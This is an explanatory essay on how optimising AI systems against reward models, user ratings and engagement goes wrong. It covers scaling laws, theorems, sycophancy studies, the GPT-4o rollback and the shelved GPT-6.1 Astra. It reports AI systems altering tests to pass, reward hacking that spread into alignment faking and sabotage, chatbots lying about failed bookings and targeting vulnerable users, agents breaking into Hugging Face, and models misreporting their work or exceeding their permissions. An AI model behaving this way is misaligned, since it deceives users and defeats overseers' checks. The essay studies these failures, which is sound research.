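In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human opinions would have been very expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth in place of human judgement. This model labelled which answer was better in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its scores from both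 the proxy and the large model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Two simple formulas described the true score *R* well, with *d* as the square root of the KL divergence:

| Method | True score |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of *n* answers | *R* = *d*(α − β*d*) |
| Reinforcement learning | *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) |

A larger α makes the true score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score from choosing the best of *n* answers peaks at 1.25 when *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to an *n* of about 1,400. The true score returns to zero at *d* = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. The researchers chose the formula for this method using results up to the best of 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

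Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. In these experiments, a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the trade-off, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" relates its results to Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart's law. Modest random error could explain why the true score rose more slowly than the proxy, but not why it fell. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The models tested weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the paper warns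 against applying the curves to systems that are.

The experiment also treats the stand-in's ratings as the truth, so it can't detect a flaw that human raters share, such as a preference for answers that merely look good. Any gap between raters' approval and the user's benefit could make matters worse.

Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of periodically collecting fresh opinions and training a new reward model. If developers do this *k* times over the same total distance *d*, the true score rises by β*d* log *k*. With β = 0.2 and *d* = 5, ten rounds would add about 2.3 points. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for unlimited rounds. Within those limits, it supports the optimists' view, because regular retraining lets developers push further before the true score falls.

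Some newer methods train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. The researchers measured quality by having GPT-4 judge which answer was better. Adjusting the training to discourage long answers did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

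### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not say precisely how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that combines the amount of data with the amount of optimisation. If *M* is the number of comparisons in the data, *K* the largest KL divergence the developers allow, and σ the standard deviation of true quality, the average improvement in quality can't exceed

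σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The part with *K* limits how strongly a model can favour good answers without moving far from its original behaviour. The part with *M* reflects how many answers the data covers. In the mathematical model, a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it, so *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers. Even someone who knew which of those answers was best could gain no more than they would by taking the best of 2*M* random draws.

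If every answer is relevant (*p* = 1), 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4. A thousand times as much data raises the limit by only about 38%. With 1,000 comparisons, a divergence above 7.6 can't raise the limit further. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the allowed divergence in line with the logarithm of the amount of data. Developers risk overoptimisation if they allow more divergence than this, and miss possible improvements if they allow less.

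To test the formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to stand in for people. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, they scored how well each of four formulas explained the best true score as the data grew, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

| Formula for growth with *M* | Fit |
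|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out rapid growth, but for this proxy it can't distinguish the predicted formula from a plain logarithm. The predicted formula fit significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels contained no random errors. The tests involved choosing or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, so the result still needs to be confirmed with human opinions and full training.

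Encouragingly, developers may be able to estimate in advance how far they can push a proxy with the data they have. But each further gain in quality needs many times more human judgements, while a computer can easily generate more attempts. This fits Christiano's second premise, that machine learning strengthens the pursuit of measured goals faster than it improves people's judgement.

### Optimising outcomes in a complicated world

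Optimising a proxy can do limited damage, as when a chatbot's answers get slightly worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* when it would be disastrous. They consider scores that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system brings them about.

One of their examples is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and on regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system therefore loosens the limits to reduce power cuts and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent system would be safer, because engineers would probably reject its changes.

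Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if its true value falls below a chosen threshold *v*. They set this threshold no higher than what people could expect from a system that knew nothing about the world or their wishes, which is roughly the present state of affairs. Fully optimising an arbitrary score would be much worse, with a value close to zero. They prove that a score must carry a minimum amount of information about people's preferences to keep a fully capable system above the threshold:

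bits of information ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *b* is slightly above the value of fully optimising an arbitrary score, and *p* is the best chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. (This *p* is unrelated to the one in Aouad and colleagues' formula.) The bracketed part reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* appears because most safe outcomes are unattainable, so the score has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

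With *v* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the score needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which developers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive requirement because they assume that safe outcomes are far rarer than one in a million. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding system might take terabytes, and that the score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

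The conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how well a system can generalise from a few of them. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People don't learn this way, since someone who understands why one blackout is bad also understands why most others are. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value and argue that the requirement would stay very large, but they leave more realistic generalisation to later work.

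They also prove a more encouraging result, *Goldilocks' Law*. However little is known about people's preferences, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, will improve on the status quo, as long as the options that look equally good in advance are not all equally good in fact. Developers can't use the theorem to find the proxy or the right amount of optimisation. But it shows that a crude proxy can be useful when optimised moderately, even if optimising it fully would be disastrous, much like the bonus in the earlier example, where the school did best with a small one or none.

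Christiano's critics point out that people can usually correct a bad score once they notice the problem. Marklund and colleagues agree, but argue that too many failures are possible for anyone to rule them all out in advance. They suggest that a system could instead keep learning about people's preferences while it works.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies only to scores for outcomes. It doesn't cover training a system to imitate people's actions, or to take steps that an overseer approves in advance, as in MONA. This gives some support to process-based oversight. But they also think that the great promise of superhuman AI depends on scoring outcomes. For example, a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

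### What models learn when cheating pays

The mathematical results treat each score separately, but a model that learns to exploit one score may behave differently elsewhere. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an experiment on this. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

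The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage work when they used it as a programming assistant, including work on the study's own code.

The researchers then trained the model on human approval of its responses to ordinary chat requests. It behaved well in tests that resembled those chats but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks as an agent. An overseer who checked only conversations would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

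More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to behave like a rule-breaker only if it goes against the model's instructions.

The researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in normal training. The result supports Christiano's concern in his disagreement with Ngo about what systems carry over from their training, since rewards for good test results taught the model something much broader and worse than passing tests. But the remedies suggest that developers can influence which lesson a model learns, as Ngo expected.

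Later reports show that models also exploit scores outside experiments designed to encourage it. Marklund and colleagues mention recent cases of agents altering the tests for their own code to improve their benchmark results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The research organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

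Ngo proposes a safeguard in which developers keep expensive checks out of training. This safeguard is weaker against an agent that can investigate a check while taking it. Developers would then also have to prevent the agent from accessing the scorer.

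## Whether immediate approval tracks later benefit

A developer who trains a chatbot on users' approval needs to know how often people approve of help that leaves them worse off. Researchers can only find this out by measuring people's first reaction and then something closer to the benefit those people wanted. They have done this with pupils practising maths, people in a quarrel, users of the chatbot Claude and readers of social media. None of these studies followed people for years, and some took both measurements in one sitting.

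### Practice and the exam

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and others without AI. All of them later took an exam on the same material without AI.

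According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more, and Bastani and colleagues report that this version largely avoided the harm.

The practice scores were of some use, since both they and the exam scores were higher with the hint-giving chatbot than with the ordinary one. But practice scores were also higher with the ordinary chatbot than with no chatbot, while exam scores were lower. A company that compared only its own two products on practice scores would have chosen the better one without discovering that the other was worse than having no chatbot.

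Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they point out that the skills pupils may fail to learn this way matter most where AI makes mistakes and human experts have to check its work. Pupils who never learn the subject could therefore become worse at overseeing AI as well as at mathematics.

The experiment used GPT-4, now an old model, but newer models could also give pupils the answers. FutureEd cites a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. The paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

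This failure is fairly easy to correct because the exam comes soon and a teacher can mark it. The researchers also found a remedy that changed only how the chatbot helped.

### Flattering advice

People who ask for advice about a quarrel don't take a test afterwards that could show whether the advice helped. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when a chatbot takes their side. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much.

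The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where members had blamed the writer. The models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases. On more general requests for advice, they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. The table shows the estimated effect of flattery in points on seven-point scales.

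| Experiment | Quality of the advice | Wish to ask again | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the quarrel meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received unflattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

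The experiments measured participants' willingness to repair a quarrel only immediately after they received the advice, so they don't show whether anyone later apologised or lost a friend. They also had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because many people had already judged them, though those people all belonged to a single forum. In those disputes, participants gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to do what most of the forum would probably have wanted.

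Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will curb flattery, since it brings users back. OpenAI did withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered people too much. But the flattering chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users' actions only about as often as leading commercial models, so companies may correct flattery that becomes embarrassing and leave the ordinary amount in place.

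### What Claude's users rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use. They had language models check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for three ways a conversation might weaken a user's judgement.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate three kinds of distortion with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her values by pressuring her to rank economic needs above the protection of nature, or her actions by writing a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

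Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. These figures count risks rather than actual harm, and the researchers usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation.

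Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk than of rated conversations overall. This was true of all three kinds of risk and across subjects.

When a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some believed they were under coordinated surveillance and ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Most of them continued to believe it. Users whose values or actions Claude had distorted gave far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Many had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

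Approval therefore tracked harm when the user noticed it. That finding is partly circular, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by looking for expressions of regret. But it suggests that a later rating would help when the user discovers the harm in the meantime. Someone who sends a hurtful message may learn within a day that it was a mistake, much as the shoppers in the experiment on hindsight ratings learned that their television lacked a feature. A later rating may not help if an AI agrees with a user who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him, because he may be just as grateful for that agreement a year later.

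The comparison has other weaknesses. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply. People who want reassurance may also be easier to please.

Higher user ratings also don't mean that a developer's training will make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests likely to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose among them. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgement. The reward model was less biased than the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem. The researchers caution that the model they used to classify the answers was inconsistent.

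Longer experiments on well-being are another reason to be careful with ratings. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 in which people had sustained conversations with AI. Neither trial found a clear lasting benefit to psychological health or well-being. One is titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, which summarises its result.

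### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have optimised for immediate reactions for much longer than chatbot developers have. In February 2023, Twitter ranked posts largely by predicting whether a user would reply to, share or otherwise engage with them. The company had found in experiments that this ranking made people spend more time on the site than showing the newest posts first.

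Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people wanted to see the posts that Twitter's ranking selected. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

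Overall, people slightly preferred the posts Twitter selected to the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement tracked what people said they wanted, but very weakly. However, they liked the selected political posts less than the newest political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. The selected political posts also expressed much more anger and left readers with a lower opinion of the other political side.

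A company that looked only at the overall average would have concluded that its ranking gave people more of what they wanted. It would have missed the failure in political posts, which may matter more to a society than posts about sport or pets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the posts that person had said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility overall, mainly because it included fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Posts attacking the other side were about as common as before. People's stated wishes can also differ from what serves them or their society, since a voter may sincerely ask to hear only from people who agree with him. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a company with millions of posts might be able to offer civil disagreement.

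These were reactions to single posts, and they may not add up to a lasting change in opinion. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on the Facebook and Instagram rankings that followed users for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other political side. Such an experiment can still miss slower effects. For example, if writers learn to produce angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, even people who see only the newest posts will see more anger.

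### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

Users' ratings are attractive for training because they are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from them. They used a small Llama model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the Llama model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

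In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and usually gave a bad rating if the chatbot reported it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs or do other harmful things, and it learned to do so.

Most real users would object to such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reran the second setting so that only 2% of users would reward it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else good advice. It still did this when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

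Arithmetic shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 90% of ordinary users give good advice a thumbs-up, but only 40% of the vulnerable 2% do. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice then gets approval in 89.0% of conversations. If encouragement raises approval among the vulnerable users to 95%, a chatbot that encourages only them gets 90.1%. Encouraging everyone would get far less, so training favours a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart.

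Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. An overseer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2%. Williams and colleagues found that public tests for sycophancy and offensive language didn't distinguish the chatbot that targeted this group from the original model.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve some test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. A second remedy, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, worked better in some settings. But in the flight-booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

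The experiment used only simulated users, whom the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour. It shows what a model can learn from training on such users' ratings, but not how many real users would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that another of their settings, in which users had a good experience after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic.

Later research supports parts of this account. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. Conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to carry a risk to the user's judgement. This may be because people in a crisis ask for more guidance, so it doesn't show that Claude had learned to target them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery affected ordinary participants too, so a search for harm should not be limited to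 a vulnerable minority.

### When a system changes what people approve of

A later rating is a fair check on advice only if the advice hasn't changed the standards the person judges it by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her of her diet. She ends up eating fast food regularly and is truly content with it, though she would have been horrified by this at the start.

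In another example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He has no interest in them at first and scores the first theory at −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone always scores 0 and returns him to his original views, and that the system makes one choice a day for five days. The best choice then depends on whether it is judged by his original views or his converted ones.

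| Who judges the five days | Showing him a theory every day | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| The man as he is on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| The man as he was at the start | 5 × −100 = −500 | 0 |
| The man as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 |

In the last row, the system's actions affect how the man judges. If the system converts him, he later approves of all five days, including the first. Waiting until the end to ask for his judgment doesn't remove the incentive to change him, and in this example it strengthens it.

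Carroll and colleagues describe the general problem with a score *R*(*a*, θ), where *a* is the system's action and θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs, feelings and preferences. (Their full version also includes the state of the world.) An action can change θ as well as earn a score. If the system adds up the scores a person gives at the time, it maximises

*R*(*a*₁, θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂, θ₂) + *R*(*a*₃, θ₃) + …

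An AI system that maximises a person's total approval over time can raise that total by acting in ways the person likes, or by changing the person so that they like its actions. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems that maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective.

Using only the person's original preferences can go wrong, because people sometimes have good reasons to change. If the man had believed in conspiracy theories from the start, the system would keep showing them to him. The chatbots that argued people out of such beliefs might not have done so under this rule. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, which he would otherwise have come to question.

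Another answer is to have the system plan over a shorter period. Over two days, converting the man earns −100 + 100 = 0, so the system gains nothing by it, and over one day it loses 100. MONA similarly removes the reward for setting up a later success. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon helps only partially, because it can create other incentives to influence people. For example, a system that optimises only today's reward may flatter someone regardless of how that affects him later.

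A more cautious rule would reward influence only when it is clearly desirable, for example when the person would approve of it both before and after. That rule would protect the man from conversion. But suppose a boy hates piano practice at first and comes to love it after his teacher insists. His scores could be the same as the man's, −100 followed by +100, although many people would think the teacher had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence is welcome. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether a change was legitimate.

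Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including some of their own, and find faults in all of them. Some reward influence that people wouldn't want. Others are so restrictive that the system should do nothing in many situations. They are still cautiously optimistic, because parents, teachers and friends often help people in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences should count, and an AI system might do so too. But a teacher usually answers to parents and colleagues whose standards she hasn't changed, while a widely used chatbot could influence both its users and many of the people who might criticise it.

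Researchers could at least measure how much a system changes people's standards. Suppose they offer an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of a large group of voters before Alice wins an election. Four years later, 80% of the voters who had the adviser approve of her government, compared with 50% of the others. Both groups lived under the same government, so the adviser must have caused the gap. It might have taught people to notice real achievements or to expect less. The researchers could test what each group knows about Alice's record, but if both groups know the same facts and still disagree, the researchers can't tell from the survey whose standards are better.

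## What supervisors of powerful systems can do

Supervisors have to decide whether to release an AI system long before they can know its lasting effects. OpenAI has publicly explained two such decisions, at least in part. In April 2025 it released a chatbot update that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved a more capable model because of the results of its own safety tests.

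### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

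The table shows what OpenAI knew before the release.

| Evidence | Measured or judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Measured | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users, covering ratings, preferences and usage | Measured | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers' conversations with the model | Judged | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

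OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts, but launched it because users had responded well.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written guidance for its models already had an entire section against sycophancy. Yet OpenAI had not checked the model for sycophancy before the launch.

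OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second account, published within days, concluded that the company should have paid closer attention to its testers. OpenAI also committed to blocking future launches based on testers' judgements, even when user trials look good.

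The second remedy goes further, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and some Claude users remained pleased with conversations that had left them with false beliefs. But acting on every vague doubt would also have drawbacks. OpenAI's accounts don't include how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from them how reliable such doubts are.

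### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

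CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported its actions, carried on without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The *Journal* did not name them, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

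Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within its permitted scope. For example, an agent that can't open a file may ask for access or look for a way around the restriction. If developers reward only finished tasks, the workaround may score better.

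In 2025 OpenAI gave good user ratings more weight than its testers' doubts, but in 2026 it put bad safety test results ahead of a planned launch. The later decision suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to act on bad news, although it was also under heavy public scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But that decision did not require anyone to judge a long-run outcome. An overseer can compare an agent's report with a log of what the agent did on the same day, which is much easier than checking whether a flattering chatbot has damaged someone's marriage.

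On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The new model's system card, a safety report that developers publish with a model, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI released the model anyway, although a weakness in honest reporting had helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1. The decline may have been smaller this time, but outsiders cannot tell without the GPT-6.1 results.

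### What current rules cover

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to track dangerous capabilities and plan its response. A model reaches the framework's highest level for cyberattacks if, for instance, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. This criterion depends on what the model can do, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm.

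The framework originally also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, and said it would deal with persuasion through its guidance for models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement as the tracked capabilities.

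Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. This is also a test of capability, but applying it requires a forecast of harm.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. This risk covers the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers have to test their models, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. The code is voluntary, but it explains how developers can meet binding duties under the EU's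 AI Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's introductory text, this harm may build up over time.

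| Rule | Main test | Treatment of long-run effects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability, no longer including persuasion | None for persuasion |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability to manipulate | A forecast of severe harm |
| EU code of practice | Capability and estimated risk | Monitoring after release |
| AI Act's ban | Actual or likely harm | Harm that builds up can count |

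Suppose Alice's campaign uses an AI system that tells Bob, a voter, only true facts that favour her. The ban probably wouldn't apply, because the system argues openly and nobody can show that his vote harmed him. Under the code, a developer might examine whether its model could sway millions of voters like Bob. None of the four rules requires anyone to check whether people made better decisions with the system than without it.

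The AI Act also has detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that control access to education. Lawmakers have delayed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's proxies for good performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) are poorly suited to agents that carry out long tasks on their own. They think robustness comes closest to capturing the problem.

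### Keeping some measures out of training

As Ngo suggested, developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only to judge the finished system. In September 2026, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also warned that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

A reserved test gradually loses its value as developers use it. Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer keeps making bad models until one passes, the chance of a pass within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Overseers should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed. If the developer also trains the next version on the kinds of cases the last one failed, overseers need to test it on new kinds of cases.

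This costs money and slows improvement, because developers can't use some of their best information for training. It also works less well when a model can detect it is being tested. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises a proxy

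Developers can guard against overoptimisation by giving an imperfect score less weight, capping it or stopping training early. They need a source of evidence besides the score to decide when to stop.

Suppose a developer pauses training four times and each time asks experts to compare a sample of new answers with answers from the previous stage, without telling them which is which. The approval score rises at every stage, but the experts prefer the newer answers in 64% of comparisons at the first stage, 57% at the second, 46% at the third and 38% at the fourth. The developer should keep the model from the second stage, even though the later versions have higher scores.

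The experience with GPT-4o suggests testing the combined model in this way, because each change had seemed harmless on its own. Training an agent with less pressure to finish tasks loses some performance, since the agent may give up when a little more effort would have solved the problem. Experts also share some blind spots with ordinary users, and they can't tell from an answer whether a policy will work in ten years.

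### Releasing in reversible stages

Some failures appear only when people use a system in unfamiliar circumstances. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found popular drinks and seemed to do well at first, but by the end of the month it had lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish, though these mistakes did little damage because Claude controlled only a vending machine.

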